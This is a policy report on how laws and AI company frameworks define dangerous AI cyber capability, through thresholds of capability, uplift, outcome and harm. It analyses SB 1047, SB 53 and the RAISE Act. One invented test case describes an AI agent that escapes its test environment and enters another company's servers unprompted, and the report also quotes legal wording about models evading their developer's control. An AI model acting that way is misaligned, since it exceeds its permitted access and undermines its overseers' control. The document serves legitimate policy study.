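# Defining dangerous AI cyber capability by its consequences: harm, outcome and uplift thresholds in laws and company policies

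## Ways to define a dangerous cyber capability

In AI policy, a dangerous cyber capability is an ability to break into or damage computer systems that is serious enough to require someone to act. The developer might have to test the model further, add safeguards, limit who can use it, or not release it. Several governments have enacted or proposed thresholds for such capabilities, and the large AI companies have set their own in safety policies, usually called "frontier AI frameworks". Some thresholds are based on what the model can do, and others on how much it would help a criminal, an event it could bring about, or the resulting deaths and financial losses. Export controls on hacking tools, which predate these thresholds, describe what the software technically does, regardless of who uses it.

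The wording is hard to get right because the people who protect computers and the people who attack them do much the same work.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and the people who look for them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets an outsider do something the owner does not want. The US standards institute, NIST, lists more than a dozen official versions of this definition in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, most of which describe a "weakness" that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working way to use the flaw, usually a short program. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know of, so no fix exists; NIST's entry *zero day attack* uses the phrase "previously unknown". In penetration testing, the owner of a network pays specialists to break in and explain how they did it. Without the owner's permission, which security people call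 authorization, this work would be a crime.

Someone looking for a new flaw in a program reads its code, or feeds it malformed input until it crashes, and then works out whether an attacker could use the flaw to break in. The surest way to find out is to write an exploit and see if it works. The answer is useful both to a thief and to an engineer at the software company who has to decide which bugs to fix right away. "Exploits are proofs of vulnerabilities," Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, told Engadget for *Weaponizing code* (2015). He compared a security researcher without an exploit to a physicist who reports a phenomenon without an experiment.

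Skills like this are dual-use, meaning they are as useful for attacking systems as for protecting them. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) says that a language model that can identify a vulnerability helps both the attacker who wants to use it and the defender who wants to patch it first.

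Defenders and attackers do the same work until they find a flaw. The defender then reports it, while the attacker uses it on a system without the owner's consent. Even the later stages of a break-in overlap. Penetration testers also hide from antivirus software and move from one machine to the next, because a test that skipped these steps would teach the client little about real intruders. A model asked to find a hole in a web server may have no way to distinguish a defender's request from an attacker's.

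### A definition by function: "intrusion software"

A function-based definition describes what a tool does, regardless of who uses it or what effects it has. The best-known one for hacking tools comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. The group had 42 members according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Each member requires its exporters to get a licence before selling listed items abroad.

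The Wassenaar Arrangement added hacking tools to its export control lists in 2013. The British and French governments negotiated the control after the Arab Spring, which had shown how repressive governments used Western commercial software to spy on dissidents (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

The members defined "intrusion software" in two parts. First, the software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", such as a sandbox (a sealed-off area that keeps a program from doing harm outside it). Second, it must either extract or change data, or alter the "standard execution path" of a program so that the program runs "externally provided instructions". A note exempts debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and a few other products. The *EU list of dual use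 items* (2025) uses the same wording.

The control covers equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, as well as the "technology" (roughly, technical know-how) for developing intrusion software. Oddly, it does not cover intrusion software itself. In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) interpret this exclusion as a way to keep researchers free to exchange samples of malicious code. A company such as Hacking Team, which sold complete spying kits to police forces, would still need a licence.

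If a definition depends only on what the software does, a licensing officer doesn't have to guess anyone's intent, and an exporter can work out whether the software is covered before shipping it. Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, acknowledges this appeal but argues that the approach fails for software.

Researchers' first complaint was that the definition covered much ordinary defensive software. Bratus and colleagues give the example of Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts a program and changes what it does next. Engineers use it to apply security patches and to monitor and debug programs. BlackIce, which they describe as the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by altering the execution path of Windows. In their view, the two-layer structure made the problem worse because it left individual exploits uncontrolled but controlled the tools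 that produce exploits automatically. Defenders want those tools because generating exploits automatically shows which of many bugs are dangerous, and so which to fix first. A language model that writes exploits on request serves the same purpose.

Bratus later made the deeper objection that a program has no "standard" execution path that an inspector could identify from the code. The phrase can only mean the path the programmers intended, which nobody can in general work out from the code. Even programmers argue over whether an odd behaviour is a bug or a feature. The definition therefore still depends on intent, although its purpose was to leave intent out. Bratus adds that a security patch also changes an execution path to include instructions from outside.

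The patch example is weaker than it looks. An ordinary patch does not hide from antivirus software or break out of a sandbox, so the first half of the definition should exclude most patches. Bratus replies that the first half narrows the definition very little, because researchers have no interest in attack techniques that modern protections already stop, and because defenders have to learn to defeat the protective measures that ransomware uses to shield itself. This seems right for exploits, but it mostly doesn't support the patch example.

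The most concrete harm on record from the control is that Hewlett-Packard's Zero-Day Initiative pulled out of the Pwn2Own hacking competition in Tokyo. According to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*, it did so because it could not count on getting licences in real time. In the United States, the Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2015 that would have required licences for commercial penetration-testing products and potentially for any exploit sent abroad. It withdrew the rule after protests from security companies such as Symantec and FireEye and from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Most of the other harms were forecasts. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who took part in the Wassenaar talks as a technical expert, wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*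 that paperwork could have delayed the response to an attack like the WannaCry worm by days, if not weeks.

The members tried a small fix in December 2016, when they clarified the part about "command and control" of intrusion software. US congressman Jim Langevin called the change "simply insufficient" in the *Langevin Statement on Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Session*. A year later the members made larger changes by adding notes, which are listed in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017). One note exempts software that only installs updates authorized by the system's owner or operator. Others exempt technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response means giving the people who have to clean up after an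 attack the information they need.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, explains in its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) that these exemptions depend on "the end use and the end user". The US version of the control also has a general exception from licensing, but exporters may not use it if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's authorization. So although the control defines tools by their function, it relies on purpose and permission to tell defenders from attackers.

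Bratus and colleagues had wanted a definition based on permission from the start. They proposed to control "exfiltration software", which sends data out of a computer without the informed permission of the data's creator or of the machine's user or administrator. This definition fits surveillance, Wassenaar's original concern, but fits sabotage badly because a saboteur need not send data out of the computer.

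Definitions based on function still give clear answers for conventional tools. BIS can say that a vulnerability scanner, which finds vulnerabilities without exploiting them, falls outside the control, and that a penetration-testing product specially designed to launch exploits of the listed kind falls inside it. A general-purpose AI model fits such definitions much less well. On an ordinary reading, nobody has "specially designed" it for intrusion, and the exploit it writes is the item that the Wassenaar members chose not to control. People who write rules for AI have mostly turned to other wording.

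### Capability, uplift, outcome and harm

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. One of OpenAI's covers a model "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", meaning that it runs a whole attack on a decently protected system. An uplift threshold is based on how much better an attacker does with the model than without it. Amazon's threshold is "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" for a moderately skilled attacker who wants to find and exploit new vulnerabilities.

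An outcome-based threshold names an event that the model could bring about. Meta has "Automated end-to-end compromise of a best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment", meaning the takeover of a company network whose administrators have installed every patch and require more than a password to log in. A harm-based definition turns on the amount or kind of damage. Some laws count deaths or dollars. Google DeepMind's policy has a level at which a model's help with high-impact attacks leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the damage d of each possible attack multiplied by its probability p, added up over all attacks:

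expected harm = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃ + …

On this measure a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $10 billion disaster counts the same as a certain loss of $100 million.

All four examples come from a table of company thresholds, current as of January 2026, in the Frontier Model Forum's report. The Forum classifies Amazon's and Google DeepMind's wording as "capability" and only Meta's as "outcome", which suggests that the types overlap. Amazon's single sentence, for example, describes a model, a person and an attack.

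The Forum's classification also includes compute and risk thresholds. A compute threshold is set at a given amount of calculation used to train a model. It is the easiest to measure, but more computing does not always mean more danger. A risk threshold sets an unacceptable level of likelihood or severity of harm. This is closest to what people care about, but it is very hard to estimate reliably. Capability thresholds are a better guide to danger than compute and easier to measure than risk, which probably explains why companies use them most. Outcome thresholds tie the model directly to real-world damage, but somebody has to write comprehensive, realistic scenarios and then test a model against them.

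For practical purposes, the Forum suggests using compute as a first filter, then checking whether the new model is materially more capable than a reference model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) had similarly treated compute as a way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not as a test of whether their risk is acceptable. It accepts capability thresholds as a trigger for extra safety measures.

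Two thresholds recur across the companies' policies. A model crosses the first if it lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it runs an attack from start to finish without a human. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a sign of dangerous capability. The Forum concedes that words such as "significant" and "material" leave each developer to judge how much uplift is too much, and that companies do not agree on what a well-protected target is. Most of the policies concern low-skilled attackers, and few set a threshold for expert, well-funded groups, although those groups could do the greatest harm.

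An attack technique that looks advanced this year may be routine defensive practice in a few years, so some policies refer to the offense–defense balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a technology. This is sensible, but it makes whether a capability counts as dangerous depend on everyone else's security as well as on the model.

### The counterfactual baseline

Uplift is the additional risk that comes from deploying a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a method in which the developer estimates the risk if it deploys its AI assistant with safeguards, then subtracts the estimated risk if it never deploys the assistant. The second estimate starts from the counterfactual baseline, which is the tools and information that an attacker would presumably have without the model.

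The choice of baseline can decide the result. A good new model will seem to help a lot compared with a search engine alone, but may seem to help hardly at all if the baseline also includes last year's model. Amazon's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), envisages trials that compare people with access to the model and people without. But the phrase "other publicly available research or tools" leaves unclear whether a rival company's free model counts.

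*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that studies of this kind typically compare a model with internet searches, and warns against using existing models as the baseline. The worry is that small increases compound. Suppose each new model makes attackers 10 percent more effective than the last, and everybody agrees that 10 percent is too little to act on. After ten releases, attackers are about 2.6 times as effective (1.1 to the tenth power), although no single release has crossed the threshold. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make this worse. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall downloaded copies, so every open release permanently raises the minimum capability available to attackers.

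*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most of the AI companies' safety frameworks compare a new model with the current state of the art, including open-weight models. It argues that this comparison can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

In the companies' favor, withholding a new model protects nobody if criminals can already download one that is just as good, and it deprives defenders of a useful tool. But the same argument can be made for every release, so the baseline can keep rising. A fixed baseline, such as the tools attackers had in a particular year before AI was much use to them, would prevent this. It would also become less realistic every year, and before long every new model would exceed it, including harmless ones.

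The baseline includes the attacker's skill as well as the tools available. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* points out that many company thresholds don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. A developer that tests only with beginners may therefore underestimate what a skilled group could do with the same model.

### Five test cases

Five invented cases make it easier to compare one wording with another.

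1. The authorized tester. A hospital pays a security firm to break into its network, and the firm does so with a model's help.
2. The extortion group. Criminals use the same help to shut down a power operator and demand money. The damage comes to $600 million.
3. The unsupervised agent. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on its own, leaves its test environment and enters another company's servers. Nobody told it to.
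4. The patching program. A software vendor's model finds thousands of flaws, and the vendor publishes fixes. Attackers compare the fixed versions with the old ones, work backward to the flaws, and attack customers who have not yet updated.
5. The many small attacks. Ten thousand low-skilled criminals get help from a model, and each causes $200,000 of loss.

The authorized tester and the extortion group may send the model identical requests. A function-based definition treats them the same, as does a capability threshold, which applies to the model before either of them uses it. A definition based on authorization distinguishes them immediately, while one based on damage does so only after the power has gone out. A rule can also single out attacks on critical infrastructure, the class of systems whose failure would badly hurt safety, health or the economy. That class includes power supply,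 but it may well include a hospital too, so the target alone will not distinguish the two cases.

Definitions based on uplift don't fit the unsupervised agent well, because there is no attacker to help. If the agent looks around the other company's servers and leaves, there may be little damage to count either, yet most people would want an investigation. With the patching program, the vendor has acted responsibly and losses follow anyway. Whether the model made matters worse depends on what would have happened to those flaws without it. Perhaps nobody would have found them for years, or perhaps a criminal already had. This again requires a counterfactual baseline, which no one can easily test here.

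The many small attacks add up to $2 billion, more than three times the damage from the extortion group, but no single one would make the national news. They count under a rule based on total expected harm, but not under one that requires a single catastrophic event. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question how to define uplift that is spread over a population of novices, as opposed to uplift that helps one attacker achieve something very large.

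Two questions apply to every law and company policy on the subject: does its wording treat these five cases differently, and can anybody know whether a model meets its definition before the developer releases the model? Before release, a laboratory can find out whether a model writes working exploits, but it can only forecast whether a power operator will lose $600 million or a vendor's customers will be slow to install a patch.

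## California's SB 1047: "critical harm" from attacks on infrastructure

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against "critical harm". The bill defined critical harm by deaths and monetary damage, and the definition included $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, so no court ever interpreted it. Legislators had already rewritten the definition several times, and their committees published the reasons.

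The bill first filtered models by the computing power used to train them. Until 2027, a "covered model" meant one that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing to train, or one made by retraining such a model at great expense. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June hearing, estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that computing power.

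### The cyber clause

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists four kinds of critical harm: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, serious crimes that a model commits with little human supervision, and "other grave harms" of comparable severity. A cyberattack counts only if it results in mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and a covered model must have "caused or materially enabled" that harm. The model must also have carried out the attack itself or given "precise instructions" for it.

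The legislature did not specify how many deaths make "mass casualties" or which losses count as damage. If a cyberattack shut down a power company, the company would have to rebuild its computers, which is plainly damage. Its customers would also lose sales and throw away food, and the company might pay a ransom. These losses could easily exceed the cost of repairs, and a court would have had to decide whether to count them.

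The bill defines critical infrastructure by what happens when it fails, without listing any industries. It covers "assets, systems, and networks, whether physical or virtual" whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on security, the economy, health or safety in California. A power grid clearly qualifies, and a payroll company or a popular cloud service might, depending on how many other businesses would have to stop working if it failed.

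"Precise instructions" is harder to apply. The phrase covers a list of commands to type into a named control system, but not an explanation of how power companies usually arrange their networks. Much of the help attackers want falls in between. A court would probably accept an exploit as instructions, even though they are written for a computer. But if the model only points out an unknown flaw and the criminals write the exploit themselves, the model may have done the hardest part of the work without giving any instructions.

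The legislature didn't define "cyberattack" either, and the definition of critical harm doesn't mention authorization. The bill uses "unauthorized" only in reference to people who steal or misuse the model. In ordinary English, an attack happens without the victim's consent, so a court might well have read "cyberattack" to exclude authorized testing. The omission matters less here than it would in an export control, because a hospital's security test normally does no damage and so can't be a critical harm, even if it counts as a cyberattack.

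In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) asked legislators to exclude US military and intelligence operations, so that no company would be liable for "authorized government use of force". Legislators did not add this exemption, although the later SB 53 exempts lawful federal activity, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*.

### Public information and other exclusions

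The bill excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found somewhere other than a covered model. A developer would therefore not be responsible for harm from a model that repeats a published guide to a well-known security flaw. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explains that the words "ordinary person" keep the exclusion narrow, so harm from a model that combines obscure virology papers into a plan for a weapon would still count. In computer security, the equivalent of those papers might be a technical bulletin that only a specialist could turn into an attack.

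This exclusion sets an unusual counterfactual baseline, because the baseline leaves out other covered models. A company could not excuse itself by showing that a rival's equally large model gives the same answer, so the baseline would not rise with every big release. It could still rise gradually through smaller models, which the bill treats like any other public source. The exclusion also applies only to information, so it would not cover a model that breaks into a power company by itself, even if the technique is in a textbook.

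The bill also excludes harm from software that contains a covered model if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to do harm. For example, criminals might use a model to translate the menus of an attack tool that already worked.

Finally, the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model must have caused or materially enabled the harm. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often have asked whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. On that reading, rival models do matter here, because the criminals might have used a competitor's model to cause the same blackout. A developer that could not use the public-information exclusion might have avoided liability this way.

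### Duties before training and before release

Most of the duties applied before anyone had been harmed. Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to include a way to test whether the model, or a modified copy, posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm.

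Before releasing the model, or using it for much besides training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling such a harm. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take "reasonable care" to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

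SB 1047 set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable risk" or "reasonable care". Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence law, meaning the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gives a circular definition of an unreasonable risk, as one that "a reasonable person would not find reasonable". Courts would have had to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A developer that did well on all of these would probably not have broken the law even if criminals later used its model to black out a city.

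These considerations do not include the model's usefulness to defenders. A court could presumably have weighed it in deciding whether a risk was unreasonable, but the bill gave no guidance on how. The omission matters because the authorized tester and the extortion group may want to use the same model.

The bill dealt better with the unsupervised agent, which enters another company's servers and does little damage. The intrusion isn't a critical harm, but the bill required developers to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident" within 72 hours. Such incidents included a model doing something no user had requested, if the behaviour "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm. The agent's break-in would arguably qualify.

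The state's attorney general could seek civil penalties from a developer only if its violation had caused death, injury or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, so $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million. The attorney general could also ask a court for damages, which might have been far larger, or for an order to stop the violation.

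### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

The bill was originally closer to an uplift threshold. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, describes a version based on "hazardous capability". A model had this capability if people could use it to enable a listed harm in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without a covered model. The cyber harm was already $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, but deaths did not yet count. A developer that could rule out such a capability, with a margin for safety, avoided most of the bill's duties.

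Business groups objected that developers had to decide this before training began, when there was no model to test, and called it a "perpetual catch-22". The Senate Judiciary Committee answered that a developer only had to determine whether it could rule out the capability, and that most developers would find they couldn't and would adopt the safeguards. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed with the critics that this put developers in an impossible position. It removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess the risk.

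The committee also replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" and removed the "significantly more difficult" test. In the committee's example, the old wording might not have covered a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife. It might also not have covered a model that runs a cyberattack a skilled human crew could have managed.

The committee replaced the old test with the exclusion for public information. It called this solution "imperfect", partly because information on the internet might itself have come from another advanced AI. The final text partly addresses this problem by requiring a source other than a covered model, but a criminal's web page might repeat a covered model's answer without anyone knowing.

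The August 15 amendments softened the bill further. According to Calvin, they replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" because models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. They also required that the developer have caused or materially enabled the harm. Another change after the June hearing added the words "precise instructions", which narrowed the cyber clause considerably. The June wording covered damage from any cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a covered model had caused or enabled.

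The change from capability to harm closed the gap in the robot example, but it also removed a comparison that a laboratory can at least begin to test, in trials with and without the model. The loss was limited because the old definition also contained the $500 million figure, which no such trial can measure. Courts would still have had to make the comparison when deciding whether a model "materially enabled" an attack, but only after the attack had happened.

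### The extortion group, with variations

Suppose an extortion group shuts down a California power operator and causes $600 million in damage, using a zero-day exploit and the commands to run it, both supplied by a covered model. This is a critical harm under SB 1047 because the target is critical infrastructure, the loss is above the minimum, and the model gave precise instructions that an ordinary person could not have found elsewhere. But the developer has broken the law only if it failed in one of its duties, for example by not taking reasonable care.

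Whether an attack on the grid meets the cyber clause's $500 million threshold can depend on how quickly engineers restore the power. If a blackout costs $100 million a day, a six-day blackout costs $600 million and qualifies, while a four-day blackout costs $400 million and does not, even if the model gave the attacker the same help. The attorney general might argue that the shorter blackout belongs among the "other grave harms" of comparable severity. But if a court accepted that argument, the $500 million threshold would have little effect.

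In another case, an attack causes $600 million in damage, but the model gave the criminals only general advice. It suggested which employees to deceive, explained how control networks usually work, and helped them understand why their first attempts had failed. Several weeks of such advice could help an unskilled gang more than an exploit would. The advice might "materially enable" the attack without amounting to precise instructions.

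The cyber clause doesn't cover an attack on a chain of clothing stores, however large the loss. The clause on crimes by unsupervised models might apply, since it has the same $500 million minimum and doesn't restrict the target, but that would depend on how closely the criminals were directing the model. If they approved every step, only the catch-all clause could apply.

The patching program seems to fall outside the definition, as it should. The vendor's model finds flaws so that the vendor can fix them, and a fix does not give precise instructions for an attack, even if criminals can work out an attack from it. If they used another covered model to do this, that model might have provided the instructions.

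The many small attacks add up to $2 billion, but most of the victims would not be critical infrastructure. Even if they were, someone would have to decide whether the damage done by ten thousand unconnected criminals can be added together. The June draft referred to "multiple related incidents", which suggests that it can't. The final text refers to "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks", which is more ambiguous.

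### The dispute over vagueness and foresight

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the bill but criticized the dollar figure. In comments that the Senate Judiciary Committee reproduced, it called $500 million "remarkably high" and "extremely challenging to practically assess in preliminary testing". It wanted developers to address a model's ability to help attack infrastructure whether or not the damage would verifiably exceed that amount, but the legislature kept the figure.

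The institute was right about the measurement, because a test can show that a model gets into a replica of a power company's network, but the cost of a real attack also depends on the company's backups, its repair crews and the weather. On a generous reading, the figure only set the size of disaster that developers should worry about. A careful developer would have tested for the ability to attack infrastructure and assumed that the worst attacks would cost enough to reach the figure. This would have been workable, but each developer would have had to invent its own capability threshold for the tests.

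Opponents were more concerned about liability for other people's actions. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, complained on August 9 that the bill would make developers liable unless they anticipated and prevented "any and all conceivable uses" that could cause harm. Two weeks later, CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, joined a coalition letter that compared AI developers to engine makers who are "automatically liable" for any dangerous car someone builds around their engine.

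The word "automatically" was wrong by then, because the August amendments had made reasonable care the standard throughout the bill. Anthropic had also explained in July why the comparison with ordinary products is weak. A laptop maker cannot realistically stop a terrorist from planning an attack on its laptop, but a developer can train a model to refuse, so it has some duty to investigate how people might misuse the model. This argument only partly works for computer security, because a model that refuses to write exploits also refuses to help the hospital's testers.

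The coalition letter in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* argued that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". A law against misuse would separate attack from defense much better, because it would punish the extortion group and not the tester. But such a law applies only after somebody has misused the model, and extortion is already a crime.

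Two Democratic members of Congress, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), objected that the standards and tests on which the bill relied were "significantly underdeveloped". Wiener (2024) had already answered a similar letter from Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He described the bill's targets as tangible dangers, such as cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system, and pointed out that the largest developers had already promised to test for them. He wrote that if legislators waited for completely clear standards, "the result will be to never enact any legislation at all".

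Wiener's reply is a good reason to require testing but a less persuasive defense of the bill's wording. The Senate Judiciary Committee had warned in April that "reasonable" appeared in so many definitions that people might struggle to interpret the bill, and the final version relied on the word even more. Anthropic had asked legislators to delete the "vague catch-all" for other grave harms, but they kept it. Even so, in a second letter on August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this.

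### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill regulating only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He did not criticize the definition of critical harm.

This objection is strong for hacking. If the extortion group's model had cost $60 million to train, the same blackout would not have been a critical harm. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the amount of computing power in the definition, but not the $100 million minimum cost. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had noticed that legislators might have to revisit that figure if training became cheaper.

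Newsom also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system operates in "high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. Those criteria fit an AI system that runs a power station better than one that helps criminals attack it, because an ordinary chatbot can help with an attack without being installed at the station.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later called this tension the "evidence dilemma". Most evidence about cyberattacks that cause $500 million in damage comes when they happen, whereas developers can measure every year how well their models hack. Newsom announced on the day of the veto that his administration had enlisted leaders in the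 field to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

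## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: cyberattacks without human oversight

The experts Newsom enlisted after the veto published their report in June 2025. Three months later he signed Wiener's second AI safety bill, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires AI developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents, but it does not forbid them from releasing a dangerous model. New York amended its AI safety law, the RAISE Act, in March 2026 and adopted California's definition of the danger almost word for word. Under both laws, a cyberattack meets this definition only if the model carries it out without meaningful human supervision.

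### "Catastrophic risk"

The central term in SB 53 is "catastrophic risk". The law's text, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. SB 1047 used the same figure but also set a minimum training cost.

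The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

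Advice from a model can therefore be enough to meet the weapons clause, but not the cyber clause. If a gang breaks into a bank using an exploit written by a model, the cyber clause does not apply, however much the bank loses, because humans are running the attack. SB 1047 would have covered "precise instructions" for an attack on critical infrastructure. The extortion group that shut down a power operator falls outside SB 53 because its members direct the attack and because the $600 million in damage is below the minimum.

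The law doesn't specify whose supervision counts. Legislators were presumably thinking of a responsible person who could stop the model, but a literal reading also counts supervision by criminals. The clause would then cover a gang that leaves its agent running alone over a weekend, but not one that watches the agent closely and approves every step. A court would have to decide about a gang that picks the targets and then reads a daily summary.

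The gap is smaller before release, because the definition covers what could happen. If a model can attack a large company from start to finish on its own, it is foreseeable that someone will let it, even if most criminals prefer to direct attacks themselves. The cyber clause doesn't cover models that can't yet carry out an attack alone but make human attackers much more effective. Such a model could provide substantial uplift without posing a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

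Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not require the target of a cyberattack to be critical infrastructure, so an unsupervised attack on a chain of clothing stores could qualify. "Property" includes intangible property, which probably covers data. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, property does not include the value a company loses when its share price falls. Without that exclusion, a drop in share price after news of a break-in could push a large company's losses past $1 billion.

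### How "assist in a cyberattack" dropped out

An earlier version of SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025, also covered assistance with cyberattacks. Its list of "dangerous capabilities" included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". A separate item covered extortion, theft and violent felonies that a model commits with "limited human intervention".

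In a letter that the committee reproduced, CalChamber and other trade groups objected that existing software tools could already "assist in a cyberattack", so the definition did not focus on the dangers of advanced AI. They wanted legislators to consider "marginal risk", as Newsom's experts had recommended. Marginal risk is the risk that AI models add beyond the risk from earlier technology such as search engines, so this is an uplift test with that technology as the baseline. The groups also suggested leaving out some categories of risk, including "cyber threats".

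Their objection was weaker than it sounds because, as they acknowledged in the letter, a dangerous capability mattered only if it created a catastrophic risk. A model that helped no more than an ordinary scanning tool would hardly "materially contribute" to $1 billion in damage.

By September, legislators had merged the list into the definition of catastrophic risk. They had also moved cyberattacks into the clause on crimes by unsupervised models and changed "limited human intervention" to "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill's various definitions had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". It did not give a reason for dropping "assist" or keeping assistance with weapons.

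The change was probably deliberate, since legislators removed a word that the critics had singled out but kept "assistance" in the weapons clause. It is less clear whether they considered what this meant for criminal gangs. In its September analysis, the committee still defended the definition partly by arguing that a large cyberattack once required a skilled computer scientist, whereas a model can now write the malicious code. That argument supports covering assistance, and the committee had made it in the same words in July, when the bill did cover assistance. The committee also mentioned in September that models can operate "with minimal or no human prompting", which fits the final wording better.

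New York may have influenced the change. Its legislature had passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025, and that version already defined harm in terms of either weapons or autonomous conduct, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The California committee compared the two bills but did not mention borrowing from New York's.

### The "single incident" condition

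The July version counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The trade groups called this contradictory and far too broad. The final law kept only "single incident".

The many small attacks add up to $2 billion, twice the minimum, but attacks by ten thousand criminals acting separately are not a single incident. If one gang's AI agent stole $10 million from each of 200 companies over a year without human oversight, the total would again be $2 billion. "Course of conduct" would have covered that campaign, but "single incident" probably doesn't. A self-spreading program that did the same damage to the same companies in one night probably would qualify.

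The condition also helps to exclude the patching program, since the attackers attack the vendor's customers one at a time. In any case, the vendor's model attacked nobody. The authorized tester is outside the definition because a human supervises the work and the hospital suffers no great loss. Permission is not a factor, because SB 53 does not define "cyberattack" and its definition of catastrophic risk does not mention whether the system's owner agreed.

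### Public information

SB 53 excludes the risk from information that a model provides if the public can already get it, in a "substantially similar form", from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model of any size. SB 1047 had ruled out only one kind of source, the large models it covered. Under SB 53, information available only from a small model therefore doesn't count as public, so the baseline of public information does not rise as small models improve.

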